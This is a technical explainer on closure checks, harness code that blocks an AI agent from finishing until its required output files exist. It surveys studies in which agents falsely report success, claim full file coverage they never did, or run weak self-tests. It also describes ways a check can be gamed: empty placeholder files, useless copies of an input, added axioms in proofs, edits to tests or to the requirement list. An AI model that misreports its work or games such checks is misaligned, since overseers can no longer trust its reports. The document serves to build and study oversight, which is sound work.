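# Closure checks for AI agents: verifying required output files before an agent may finish

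## What a closure check is and where it sits in an agent's run

A closure check is code that runs when an AI agent signals that it has finished a task. It identifies the output files the task requires, tests whether each one exists and is usable, and sends the agent back to work if any file fails. An agent here is a language model that works on a task in a loop, calling tools such as a command line or a file editor and reading the results. The closure check is part of the harness (also called a "scaffold"), the software around the model that runs the loop, executes the tool calls and decides when the run ends. Developers add closure checks because agents sometimes report success when required files are missing, and because many harnesses rely only on the model's signal to determine that the work is over.

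### From task text to grade

Suppose a task asks an agent to read a folder of sales records, write monthly totals to `output/totals.csv` and put a one-page summary in `output/summary.md`. These two files are the task's output artefacts, the results the agent must leave behind. The harness sends the model the task text and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text, a tool call or both. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a command to list the folder, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.

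Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the company's Claude models, describes a short run of this kind. The user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. Claude runs the test suite and gets three failures. It reads the source file and the tests, then edits the source and reruns the suite, and all three tests pass. Its next reply contains only text reporting the fix, and the loop ends. The run takes four turns, where a turn is one model call plus any tool calls it produces.

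On a benchmark, the grader, which is the benchmark's own scoring code, inspects what the agent left behind and assigns a score. It runs after the agent has stopped, and the agent normally has no access to it. A closure check runs after the agent signals that it is done but before the harness ends the run, so the agent can still write a missing file.

### How a run ends

An agent ends its own run with a finish signal, and harnesses differ in what they accept as one. Some give the model a tool only for finishing. The UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent* page describes such a tool, `submit()`, in Inspect, the institute's software for evaluating models. Other harnesses end the run at any reply without a tool call, as in the `auth.ts` example. This is simpler, but it ends the run too early when a model writes that it is about to call a tool but doesn't. Inspect answers such a reply with a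 message asking the model to proceed, or to call `submit()` if it believes the task is complete.

GitHub's *The agent loop*, the documentation for the company's Copilot command-line agent, distinguishes two events that other harnesses merge. `session.idle` fires whenever the loop stops, while `session.task_complete` fires only if the model explicitly marks the task complete. When Copilot runs unattended and the model stops without marking the task complete, the harness sends a reminder and restarts the loop, regardless of what is in the workspace.

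*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examines how 17 widely used agent frameworks decide whether to continue or stop. In 13 of them, the decision depends on something the model generates: a finish call, a reply without a tool call, or an agreed phrase in the text. Three compute it from the program's own state or from a counter, and the documentation for the remaining one did not make the method clear. The researchers chose the frameworks for coverage rather than by sampling, so 13 of 17 is not an estimate for the whole field, but it does show that leaving the decision to the model is ordinary practice.

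The form of the signal also affects how runs go. In a test with 12 scripted scenarios and eight deployed models, Wang and colleagues compared a loop that stopped on a reply without a tool call with one that required a status marker in the text. Under the no-tool-call rule, 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent wrote a message at a point that called for action. The marker version still did worse. It completed 13.0 percentage points fewer tasks, and 22.7% of its runs ended because the model left the marker out. (Only the marker version carried reporting instructions, so the comparison is between whole configurations and does not isolate the stopping rule.)

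The same survey found that in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, a reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to FINISHED, which the code defines as having completed the current task. OpenHands has a separate status, STUCK, for runs that cannot proceed. This matters for closure checks because an agent that pauses halfway to describe its plan is recorded as finished.

Runs can also end without a finish signal. Harnesses cap turns, spending or time. In the `auth.ts` run, a cap of two turns would have stopped Claude before it edited anything. The UK AI Security Institute advises setting a clock limit alongside any limit on working time, because working time can undercount. Inspect by default ends a run when the conversation fills the model's context window, the most text the model can take in at once. The process can also crash. A closure check tied to the finish signal does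 not run in any of these cases, and the grader gets whatever is on disk at that moment.

### The three parts of a closure check

A closure check needs a list of the output files the task requires, a test for each file, and a rule for what happens when a test fails. Here the list is `output/totals.csv` and `output/summary.md`. The test may check only that the file exists, or it may also check that the CSV file opens and contains rows. When a test fails, the harness usually blocks the agent from finishing, reports to the agent which file failed, and lets the loop continue, up to a maximum number of blocked attempts.

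Let *R* be the required list, *ω* the state of the workspace when the finish signal arrives, and *t<sub>r</sub>*(*ω*) the result of the test for item *r*, equal to 1 if it passes. The check accepts the finish exactly when *t<sub>r</sub>*(*ω*) = 1 for every *r* in *R*. If the code finds no file names in the task text, *R* is empty, so the check accepts every finish and no error appears.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) builds the same three parts around claims instead of files. A trusted description of the task lists the claims that a finished run must support. Each claim has to point to the record of a successful tool call, and code recomputes the claimed value from that record. The verifier returns COMPLETE only if all required claims pass, and CONTINUE otherwise. Two of the paper's points also apply to file checks. The guarantee assumes that the list states what the task's author intended,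 and giving up is a separate decision, since a failed test does not prove that the agent cannot recover.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) strictly limits what a check may read and change. It defines a worker as a procedure that takes a specification and a workspace, may modify the workspace, and returns a transcript. A gate is a procedure that maps the workspace alone to a verdict. The gate may not modify the workspace or read the transcript, because a worker that describes its work persuasively would otherwise be "talking directly to its own judge". *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) also bans modification but lets its gate read the agent's claims alongside the evidence for them. The stricter rule is only a small restriction when checking output files, because the check can inspect them directly. Without the ban on modification, a check in either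 design could create a missing `summary.md` as an empty placeholder and then count the file as present.

Closure checks have no settled name. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses "finish gate" for a check on agents that operate desktop software. In one of its examples, an agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A complete copy was in the downloads folder, but the calendar's own store held only eight events, so the gate did not let the agent finish. The gate does the job of a closure check, but it is a prompted model with read access to the machine rather than fixed code. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the job to a "verifier", which must find evidence for the progress an agent reports before that progress counts. The term "stop hook" comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic lists `Stop` among the events to which users can attach their own code. A closure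 check can run from this hook, but the hook does not test anything by itself.

"Completion gate" is the term most likely to mislead, because papers use it for different things. *ElephantBroker* (2026) uses it for a check that looks up each required proof and tells the agent which ones are missing. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues use it for reopening the run so that the agent can check its own work. Agent code from Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, has a related mechanism called a "continuation guard", which rejects a reply without a tool call while items on the agent's plan are unfinished. Its list comes from that plan, so it would not include an output that the agent never planned for.

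### Grader, self-check and reviewer

Three other mechanisms also examine an agent's work, and they differ from a closure check in who runs them, when, and with what information.

| Mechanism | Who runs it | When | What it can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure check | Harness | At the finish signal, before the run ends | Task text and workspace |
| Grader | Benchmark | After the agent has stopped | Final workspace, plus hidden tests or expected answers |
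| Self-check instruction | The agent itself | At the start, during the work or at the finish | Everything in the agent's own conversation, and the workspace |
| Reviewing model | A second model, called by the harness | Before the harness accepts the work | Task text and workspace; in some designs also the agent's transcript |

A closure check can establish that `totals.csv` opens and has twelve rows, while the grader can compare those rows with the right totals. Inspect allows one attempt by default, but if a developer sets `attempts=3`, the task's own scorer evaluates each submission and the agent may try again after an incorrect one. This removes the distinction between checking and grading, because the agent gets information about the answer that a closure check, which never calls the scorer, would not provide.

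A self-check instruction asks the agent to examine its own work. Agents seldom do this unprompted. Zhang and colleagues found that their coding agents ran a recognised checking command after only 6.2–13.6% of the turns in which they edited files, before the next edit or the end of the run. Two of their cases show how a self-check differs from a closure check. On one task, an agent built on the model MiniMax-M2.5 inspected its output files and counted their rows, but missed that the task required a particular orientation for the edges of a graph. When instructed to verify its work, the agent returned to that requirement, corrected the file and passed. A test for existence and row count would have accepted the faulty version. But an agent checking its own work can also delete needed files, unlike code that only reads the workspace. On another task, the agent given the instruction deleted a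 repository to prepare for one more test, lost a deployment script with it, and failed a task that it had passed without the instruction.

A reviewing model, or critic, is a second model that judges the quality of the agent's work. In the designs of Zhang and colleagues, it starts with a fresh conversation, receives the task and access to the live workspace, runs its own checks and returns findings to the agent. It is not permitted to modify the deliverable. A critic can catch a wrong number or a weak summary, which a file test cannot. Its verdict is a model's judgement, so it may change if the critic reviews the same workspace again.

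### Finished work and declared finishes

Whether an agent has finished a task is a different question from whether it says it has, and most benchmarks record only some mixture of the two. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures them separately. Its agents act in simulated houses, where they have to find an object, switch something on or put one thing into another. They see only first-person camera images, get no message on whether an action worked, and must end each episode with a report, which code compares with the hidden state of the simulation. The score *W* is 1 if the final state satisfies the goal. The score *B* is 1 only if *W* is 1, the last action was a report, and the report matches the final state. The table lists the four resulting outcomes and what a closure check would do in each.

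| | Finish declared | Finish never declared |
|---|---|---|
| **Work done** | Verified success: the check accepts | Post-attainment drift: the check never runs |
| **Work not done** | Unsupported commitment: the check refuses, if its tests can detect the gap | Missed execution: the check never runs |

A closure check is meant for the lower left cell, where the agent stops before the task is done. Wang and colleagues describe an example from a customer-service benchmark in which the task required a connection of at least 200 Mbps, but the model called `done()` when the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps. If the agent also reports that the task succeeded, the case is a false success. An agent can also stop early without claiming success. In a harness that ends the run on any reply without a tool call, an agent that only paused to explain itself belongs in the same cell, and a closure check also sends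 it back to work.

Some agents finish by reporting that they failed. *Done, But Not Sure* accepts "fail" as a matching report when the goal is unmet, although the episode still scores *B* = 0. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of robot manipulation, tells agents to call `done` when the task is complete or when they cannot proceed, and to state in a separate field whether they claim success. A closure check that tests only for files will block an agent that honestly reports failure as well as one that falsely claims success, so its failure rule needs some way to let the agent stop.

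A closure check cannot catch the episodes in the upper right cell, where the agent reaches the goal but never reports it, and for some models there are many of them. Across 1,000 episodes, the vision-language models Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes, but on *B* they scored 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes and then used up its steps without a report in 201 of them, mostly by continuing to move around. Chen and colleagues also tried telling the agents when an object was too far away or a path was blocked. InternVL then ran into fewer blocked paths, but its share of episodes without a report barely changed. These rates come from household simulations with no feedback and will not carry over to agents that can list a directory. Newer models also sometimes stop without declaring that they are finished.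 In *CodeActionBench*, agents built on the model Astra called `done` in 72 of 75 attempts, and agents built on Opus did so in 63 or 54, depending on the harness.

For file tasks, the failure in the upper right cell may also do less harm. If `totals.csv` and `summary.md` are correct and on disk when the time runs out, a grader that reads only the files will still award the points. The agent still wastes the time and money it spends after the work is done, and it sometimes ruins the files by continuing to edit them. The reminders in Inspect and Copilot help when a model stops calling tools, because they prompt it to either declare that it has finished or continue the task, but they do nothing for an agent that keeps calling tools.

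## How often agents finish with required work missing

Agents often end a failed task by reporting success, but in most of the runs that researchers have examined closely, the required files were on disk. Published failure rates therefore overstate how many failures a closure check could catch by looking for files. In the sales-records task, the agent might fail to write `summary.md`, it might write the wrong totals in `totals.csv`, or it might report that it read every record when it skipped half of them. A plain file check, which just tests that each required file exists and is not empty, would catch only the missing summary. Most studies count wrong files or false reports, and few count missing files separately.

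### Missing files

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, come closest to a direct count. They converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format and then analysed about 5,900 failed runs on hard tasks. The runs came from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in its vendor's own harness and in a shared one called Terminus-2. A model judge read each run together with the task, the grader's code and the grader's output, and assigned up to three failure types from a list of 12. The type for missing output is "Silent Deliverable", and the judge applies it in three steps:

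1. Identify the required artefact and its location from the task instruction or the grader's code.
2. Look in the grader's output for a complaint that the artefact is missing or empty. If there is one, the run counts.
3. Otherwise, search every tool call for evidence that the agent produced the artefact. If there is none and the agent treated the task as complete, the run counts.

The rubric excludes a run if the agent produced any version of the artefact, even a partial or wrong one. It also excludes runs in which the agent admitted the work was incomplete or asked for help, and runs that crashed or timed out before the agent could have produced anything. It puts a run under a separate type, "Plan Over Implementation", if the last message announces a step the agent never takes, such as writing the file.

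Silent Deliverable applied to 4.9% of failed runs, pooled across the six combinations of model and harness. The rate was lowest for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, at 1.4%, and highest for Gemini in Terminus-2, at 7.3%. GPT-5.4 had a rate of 4.9% in Terminus-2, so the harness affects the rate even for the same model. Wrong factual answers and specific bugs in the agent's code were much more common, appearing in 23–27% and 15–23% of failed runs respectively.

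A closure check would catch some runs that the rubric excludes. If a harness ends the run when the agent replies without a tool call, an agent that announces a file and then stops, or that asks for help, finishes with the file missing. The rubric may also include runs that the check would not catch, because the judge must lean towards a match when in doubt and the rubric covers function definitions and patches as well as files. A file saved to the wrong folder can also trigger the grader's complaint in step 2. The labels are reasonably reliable. On the six failure types that Shi and colleagues report separately, including this one, the judge's agreement with human labels averaged 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two panels of human annotators reached 0.71 with each other.

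In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro sometimes ask the user a follow-up question. There is no user to reply, so the run can end before the agent writes its report. A closure check could keep the agent from finishing until the report exists.

A closure check cannot help when the agent never signals that it has finished. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of how model rankings change with the harness, describes two such runs by the model Kimi K3. In a harness called PI, the agent started an image-editing command that never returned. PI's shell has no default time limit, so the run hung until the 40-minute deadline and left no output file. In OpenHands, the agent repeated the same malformed edit call four times, and the harness stopped it before it had written any code. OpenHands ended 55 runs in the study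 for repeating an identical failing action, and only one of them scored above zero.

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) measures early stopping on a much larger job. Agents start with an empty workspace and must build a whole Python library from its specification, which the original project's tests then grade. The benchmark records an "early termination" when the agent calls the finish tool within 100 turns, and a "non-finish" when it never calls the tool, because it is waiting for the user or has run out of time.

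| Model | Finish call within 100 turns | No finish call | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 37.0% |

These rates are based on turn counts, so they don't show how many runs lacked a file. An agent that finishes in 80 turns may have written every module, and Claude Sonnet 4, which never stopped early, still passed only 37% of the tests. The GPT-5 row is relevant to where a closure check should run, because GPT-5 often paused to ask whether it should go on. A check tied only to the finish tool would never have run in those cases. A check that runs at any reply without a tool call could have sent the agent back to work.

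Some failures on this benchmark came from missing files. Agents sometimes left out `__init__.py`, the file that marks a folder as a Python package, so the tests could not import the code. Each specification includes the expected directory structure, so a closure check could have looked for such files. But the paper groups these failures with other import errors, and the models tested date from 2025.

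### Files that exist but fail the task

In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents a published paper, its code and a fresh virtual machine, and asked them to get the code running. A hidden grader then ran a small version of an experiment from the paper. Five models each attempted 51 tasks in OpenHands and passed between 7.8% and 51.0% of them. Of the 255 runs, 181 failed. The agent ended 102 of the failed runs itself, and the other 79 hit a time or step limit.

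The instructions also required a file named `RUNBOOK.MD` that recorded the setup status as SUCCESS, PARTIAL or FAILED. Of the 102 failed runs that agents ended themselves, agents reported SUCCESS in 60 and PARTIAL in 32, so the file existed in at least 92. In the other ten, the agent may have reported FAILED or left no runbook. Agents also ended 59 successful runs themselves and reported PARTIAL in one, so they reported SUCCESS in at most 58. At least half of the SUCCESS reports in runs that agents ended themselves were therefore wrong. PARTIAL was much more informative, since 32 of the 33 runs with that label failed.

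Most of these agents had tested their work. GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended 32 failed runs themselves, and in all 32 the agent had first run a meaningful check on the code. The check tested the wrong thing, was weaker than the grader's, or missed a requirement specific to the task. Wang and colleagues call this "self-validation drift". The two weakest models, GPT-5.4-Mini and Grok-4.20, ended 70 failed runs themselves, and in 16 of those the agent ran only a shallow check, such as importing the package or printing its help text.

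One of the drift cases involved AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the method's library, wrote a short test around a toy model and recorded SUCCESS when it passed. The grader then ran the paper's training script, which crashed because the `huggingface_hub` package was missing. A file check could not have predicted the crash, because only the grader's own training run creates `rank_pattern.json`, the output file the grader checks for.

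Some DeployBench failures involved missing files other than the runbook. On 50 of the 51 tasks, at least one model failed. On 23 of those 50, a failed run had binaries, datasets, model checkpoints or outputs that were missing or in the wrong place. A closure check could catch some of these faults if the task named the paths. The count is of tasks, not runs, and most of the tasks also had other faults, so it does not give the share of failed runs due to missing files.

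Newer runs show the same gap between testing and success. Kimi K3, running in a harness called openJiuwen, failed 45 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of hard command-line tasks. Li and colleagues reviewed all 45 failures. In 35 of them, the agent ended with a final report, and each time it said it had verified every requirement. In three of those 35, the agent had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something other than its own output, such as a defect in its test code. The grader then failed the items the agent had dismissed.

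In one of the 45 tasks, Kimi had to design a chip for an 8-bit game console so that the video output matched a reference image pixel for pixel. Kimi could not see the reference, so it built its own model of the console to compare against. Its repairs removed most of the mismatch. It then compared frame 60 from the console model with frame 40 from the chip design, found no difference and reported pixel-perfect output. When the harness prompted it to check again, it reused the same comparison. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. A check for required output files would have accepted both this design and the one from a different harness, in which Kimi fixed the remaining defect and passed.

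Agents can also complete most of a task but leave something out. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) scores each task by the parts the agent completes. Across 274 office, coding and similar tasks, with ten models in seven harnesses, 50.8% of runs scored at least 0.80 out of 1, but only 26.2% earned full credit. About a quarter of all runs therefore completed most of the task but had something missing or wrong.

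One of their examples shows how an agent can check its files and still miss one. GPT-5.6 Luna had to collect application documents, and one participant had sent a revised résumé and an earlier declaration that was still valid. The agent downloaded only the résumé, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the participant an unnecessary reminder. Later it verified the files it had selected and found no problem. A closure check that took its list of required files from the agent's selection would also have missed the declaration.

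### Reports that misstate the work

The best-known figures on false success come from benchmarks where agents change a database rather than produce output files. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed two of these: tau2-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests, and AppWorld, where they use personal apps for payments, music and shopping.

On tau2-bench, Advani sorted 1,730 failed runs from eight model families by the wording of the agent's last message. About 36% were false successes, in which the agent reported success even though the run had failed, 44% were honest failures, and the rest were unclear. In a manual review of 200 runs, 91.5% of these labels were correct. False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

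In Advani's analysis of AppWorld runs, agents write their own verdict, success or fail, to a status field. Of the 1,879 failed runs with such a verdict, 1,425 (75.8%) claimed success. This figure excludes two of the four agent designs because they write "success" whenever they finish. It also excludes 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped midway and wrote no status. If all 3,120 count as failures, the share of false successes falls to 28.5%. The models are old, from the period of GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. In a typical false success, the agent read a lot of data, changed nothing and then declared the task complete. A test of the app's database could catch that, but a test for files could not.

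Using a second model to read the transcript and catch false claims worked poorly. Advani asked five judge models whether tau2-bench agents had completed their tasks, and used AUROC to measure how well the answers separated false successes from real ones. AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. The same judge scored 0.63 when given the full task specification.

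The judges were responding to confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness when the runs contained phrases such as "successfully updated", whether or not the work had succeeded. They also treated an honest admission of failure as a stronger sign of failure than a false claim of success. AppWorld agents write no closing message, and there the judges took long sequences of actions as evidence that the work was done, with a best AUROC of 0.54.

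Simple classifiers trained on labelled runs did much better, scoring 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. When the tau2-bench classifier flagged a tenth of all runs for review, it found 72% of the false successes, against 13% for the best judge. But half of the runs it flagged were false alarms, too many for a harness to stop agents from finishing based on the classifier alone. The judges in these tests saw only transcripts, so the results do not rule out using a reviewing model that can inspect the workspace.

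A report can also be false when the deliverable exists. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review every file in a collection. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as opening it. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% either claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. A file check would accept these incomplete reviews because the review file exists. Only eight runs, all by open-weight models, initially produced no review, and all eight produced one when the researchers repeated them.

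Sometimes an agent produces the correct files but delivers them to the wrong place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies false claims in coding agents' reports and finds that 69.3% overstate what the work achieved. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository instead of the contributor's copy, which held the branch tracked by the pull request it was meant to update. A check limited to the local workspace would have missed this error.

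### How many failures a file check could catch

Only Shi and colleagues and DeployBench provide usable numbers. In the Harbor data, about one failed run in 20 had no deliverable. In DeployBench, agents ended 102 failed runs themselves, and at most 10 of those runs lacked the runbook. All 10 came from GPT-5.4-Mini and Grok-4.20, while the three stronger models produced the runbook in all 32 of theirs. A plain file check could probably catch about 5% of failed runs on hard tasks, with a range from almost none to 10% depending on the model and harness.

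The effect on scores would be smaller. Suppose an agent fails 70% of its tasks, and 5% of those failures are due to missing files. If the check caught all of these cases and the agent then completed those tasks correctly, its pass rate would rise by 3.5 percentage points. The real gain would be lower, because some agents that deliver nothing cannot do the task.

Checks that open the files could catch more, but these sources do not show how much more. Shi and colleagues report output in the wrong format, such as invalid JSON or a missing key, only as part of a group with five other failure types, including timeouts and unverified claims. That group accounts for 17–24% of failed runs, depending on the model and harness. The review of 45 Terminal-Bench failures does not record how many runs lacked a file.

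The largest gap in the evidence is in tasks with several outputs, where a closure check might be most useful. An agent that writes `totals.csv` but omits `summary.md` has produced part of the deliverable, so the Silent Deliverable rubric may exclude the run. Yao and colleagues show that nearly complete work is common, but their scores do not distinguish a missing file from a wrong one. The 5% estimate could therefore be too low for these tasks.

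## Working out which files the task requires

A closure check can catch a missing file only if the file is on its required list. The most reliable list is one that a person has written separately from the instructions. Where none exists, the harness has to build the list from the task text, from a model's reading of that text, or from tests in the workspace. A short invented task shows where each method goes wrong:

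> Read /data/orders.csv, write a cleaned copy to /out/clean.csv, save a summary as report.md, and list any dropped rows in /out/dropped.csv. Do not change orders.csv.

The agent must always produce `/out/clean.csv` and `report.md`. It must also produce `/out/dropped.csv`, but only if the cleaning removes rows. The input file, `/data/orders.csv`, must stay unchanged.

### Declared outputs

An explicit identifier is a path, file name or other label by which the task or its metadata names a required output outright. A declared output contract collects these identifiers in a form that code can read. For the orders task it could look like this:

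```yaml
outputs:
  - path: /out/clean.csv
  - path: report.md
  - path: /out/dropped.csv
    optional: true
unchanged:
  - /data/orders.csv
```

The harness reads the list of required files directly from the contract, so it doesn't have to interpret any English. Such contracts are older than language-model agents. *Boutiques* (2017), a format for describing applications so that computing platforms can run them, gives every output file an identifier, a name and a path template. The platform uses these to find the files it should save, and can raise an error if one is absent. A template can include input values, so an output can be named after an input file. An author can also mark an output as optional, or use a wildcard to declare a group of files.

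An identifier can also point to something inside a file. The agent in *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026) writes formal proofs that a computer can check. For a proof task, its completion checker locates the target file and the theorem's position in it, requires the file to compile, and looks for a proof of each requested statement. It reports any proof that ends in `Admitted.`, which makes the software accept a statement without proof. But it does not reject axioms that the agent adds outside the requested statements, so the agent could assume the hard part of a proof as an axiom and still pass.

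A contract covers only the requirements its author writes into it. *PlanCompiler* (2026), a system for running multi-step data tasks, attaches declared criteria to each of its benchmark tasks, such as a file at a given path or a table with an exact number of rows. Its developers later added a criterion for sort order, because a table sorted in the wrong direction could pass the existing ones.

Someone also has to write the contract. The GitHub user zhjai (2026) gives an example in the tool *agent-completion-gate*, where an agent is asked to add a monthly sales report page. The agent builds the page and the tests pass, but the CSV export is missing. The tool catches this only because a person listed `exports/monthly.csv` in a manifest, its name for the contract. To reduce the effort, the tool can have the agent draft the criteria and show them to the user in plain language for confirmation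 before the task starts. If the user skips this confirmation, the tool reports a pass as `SELF-CHECK-OK` and does not mark the task complete.

The agent must not be able to edit the list, because it could then finish by deleting the entry for a file it never wrote. zhjai keeps the manifest outside the folders the agent can write to. Under a similar rule in the preview documentation for AgentScope, a framework for building agents, authorised agents may record evidence that they have met a requirement but may not rewrite the requirements. On a benchmark, the harness also should not copy the contract from the grader or look it up by task ID, because the agent would then benefit from information about the scoring.

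### Paths matched in the task text

Without a contract, the cheapest method is to search the task text for strings that look like file names. In Python, one line is enough:

```python
re.findall(r"[\w./-]+\.(?:csv|json|md|txt)\b", task)
```

The pattern matches any run of letters, digits, underscores, dots, slashes and hyphens that ends in one of four extensions. On the orders task it returns five strings, which refer to four distinct files.

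| String | What it is | Effect of requiring it to exist |
|---|---|---|
| `/data/orders.csv` | The input | Passes before the agent has done anything |
| `/out/clean.csv` | A required output | Correct |
| `report.md` | A required output with no directory | Correct if the check looks in the right folder |
| `/out/dropped.csv` | An output needed only if rows were dropped | May block a finished run in which no rows were dropped |
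| `orders.csv` | The input again, by its short name | Blocks every run that starts outside `/data` |

The last row is the most harmful case. If the agent's working directory is `/app`, the check requires `/app/orders.csv`, which the task doesn't need. The easiest way for the agent to pass the check is to put a useless copy of the input there.

The method takes almost no compute, gives the same answer every time, and uses a rule that a developer can read and correct. A second rule can sort the matches by the verb before them, so that "read" marks an input and "write", "save" or "list" marks an output. This rule sorts the first four strings correctly, but it fails on a sentence such as "Convert orders.csv to clean.csv", where one verb governs both an input and an output.

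The pattern also misses some files. Quesma's *The Anatomy of a Harbor Task*, a guide to writing tasks in the Harbor benchmark format, recommends mentioning the expected output location. Its sample task, which does so, requires the agent to compile the Go program in `/app/src` into a working binary at `/app/bin/main`. The pattern returns nothing for this task because neither path has an extension. A pattern for strings that start with a slash would find the binary, but it would also return the source folder, and it would miss `report.md` in the orders task.

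Some matches are wrong in ways that are easy to overlook:

- `totals.csv.gz` becomes `totals.csv`, because the pattern stops at the first extension it knows.
- A file called `monthly report.md` becomes `report.md`, because the pattern does not allow spaces.
- The web address `https://example.com/prices.csv` becomes `//example.com/prices.csv`, which is unlikely to exist on the agent's machine.

Each of these strings would make the check reject a finished run. A developer can fix these cases one by one, but new tasks will bring more.

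### A list drawn up by a model

A language model can identify from context that `orders.csv` is an input, "any dropped rows" is a condition, and "a one-page summary" is an output, even if the task gives no file name for it. However, its answer can change from one call to the next, and it can leave out a file or invent one.

*OneDayAgent* (2026), a harness for long tasks, calls a model to inspect the finished work. The model receives the task description, the agent's summary and the generated files. Under its prompt, it must judge the work from the files, not the summary, and fail the work if core deliverables are missing or empty. It returns a list of only the critical items that are missing. In the orders task, the model would have to decide for itself whether `report.md` is critical.

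This design doesn't record what the task requires before the model looks at what the agent produced. If the model sees two good CSV files in the folder, it may judge the work complete and overlook the missing summary. It is safer to have a model list the required outputs from the task text alone, before the agent starts. The harness stores that list, and code checks each entry when the agent signals that it has finished.

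OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a Goal mode that keeps no separate list of required files. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the goal text serves as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, the software developer Willison (2026) reports that the feature seems to work mainly through two prompts that the harness inserts at the end of a turn. Such a prompt can tell the agent to restate the goal as a set of deliverables and find evidence for each. But the same model interprets the goal and does the work, so if it misread "save a summary as report.md" at the start, it may misread it again when checking.

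Code can catch files that the model invents. For each file, the harness has the model return the path, the role (input, output or example), any condition, and the exact words in the task that call for the file. For `/out/dropped.csv`, those words are "list any dropped rows in /out/dropped.csv". Code then discards any entry whose quoted words don't appear in the task. To catch omissions, the harness can also run the pattern and have the model assign a role to every string the pattern matches. The model may still misjudge a named file, but it can't silently skip one that the pattern found.

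### Tests and checkers in the workspace

Many coding tasks come with tests, which often specify the exact file to open and what it should contain. If the workspace of the orders task contained a script that loads `/out/clean.csv` and checks its columns, the harness could take the path from the script. It could also run the script at the finish signal, and would then not need to list the files the script checks.

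*Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for small models that run on a laptop. Before letting the agent finish, the harness runs the task's own tests, but only if the working directory contains a test file. Wang and Huang disclose that on two tasks in their main comparison, that file was the benchmark scorer's own test. The results on those tasks therefore don't show how well the harness would do with independent tests.

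Most benchmarks hide the grader, so the harness may not be able to get the list of required files from it. Li and colleagues compared harnesses and found that none exposed the acceptance criterion during the run, so each agent had to construct its own. Tests the agent writes are a poor source for the list, because they cover only the outputs it already had in mind. The harness can exclude these tests by recording which test files exist before the agent starts. It should also record the contents of those files, since an agent can edit a test until it passes.

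Visible tests may cover only part of the task. The imagined script for `/out/clean.csv` would pass even if `report.md` did not exist. Scorers have similar gaps. One of Wang and Huang's benchmark tasks asks for six outputs from a file of sensor readings, including a plan, a cleaned version of the data and the script that cleans it. The scorer checks all of them except the plan, so a list built from it would let an agent finish without writing the plan the user had asked for. Tests should therefore add entries to the required list and never remove any.

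### Rules for difficult cases

Each method produces file names or descriptions. The rules below for handling them apply whichever method the harness uses.

Input files that the agent only reads do not belong on the list of required outputs. To help identify them, the harness can record which of the named files exist before the agent starts. In the orders task, only `/data/orders.csv` should exist at that point. This method fails when the task is to edit an existing file, as in "correct the prices in catalogue.json", because that file is both input and output. Since it exists from the start, the check has to test its contents, or at least whether they have changed.

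**Prohibitions.** If the task says "Do not change orders.csv", the harness has to compare the file before and after the run, because an existence check would still pass if the agent had overwritten it. The harness computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint of its contents, before the run and again when the agent signals that it has finished. If the hashes differ, the agent has changed the file. Quesma's sample task forbids changes to any Go file, so the harness has to hash every file ending in `.go`. The harness should also keep a copy of each protected file. Without one, the agent may be unable to undo the change when the harness refuses to let it finish.

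**Examples.** Task authors often use file names to illustrate a format, as in "name each file by month, for example 2026-01.csv". The check should not require a file that is named only in an example or a sample command. The harness can still pass examples to the model that draws up the list, as a guide to how the real outputs should look.

**Conditional outputs.** The check should require `/out/dropped.csv` only if the agent dropped rows. Code can often determine this by comparing the row counts of `/data/orders.csv` and `/out/clean.csv`. If the clean file has fewer rows, `/out/dropped.csv` is required. If the counts match, the check should let the agent finish with or without it. Many conditions are harder to compute, such as "write errors.log if anything looks suspicious". *Boutiques* lets authors mark such files as optional. A closure check can do the same and mention the file in a reminder,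 but still let the agent finish without it.

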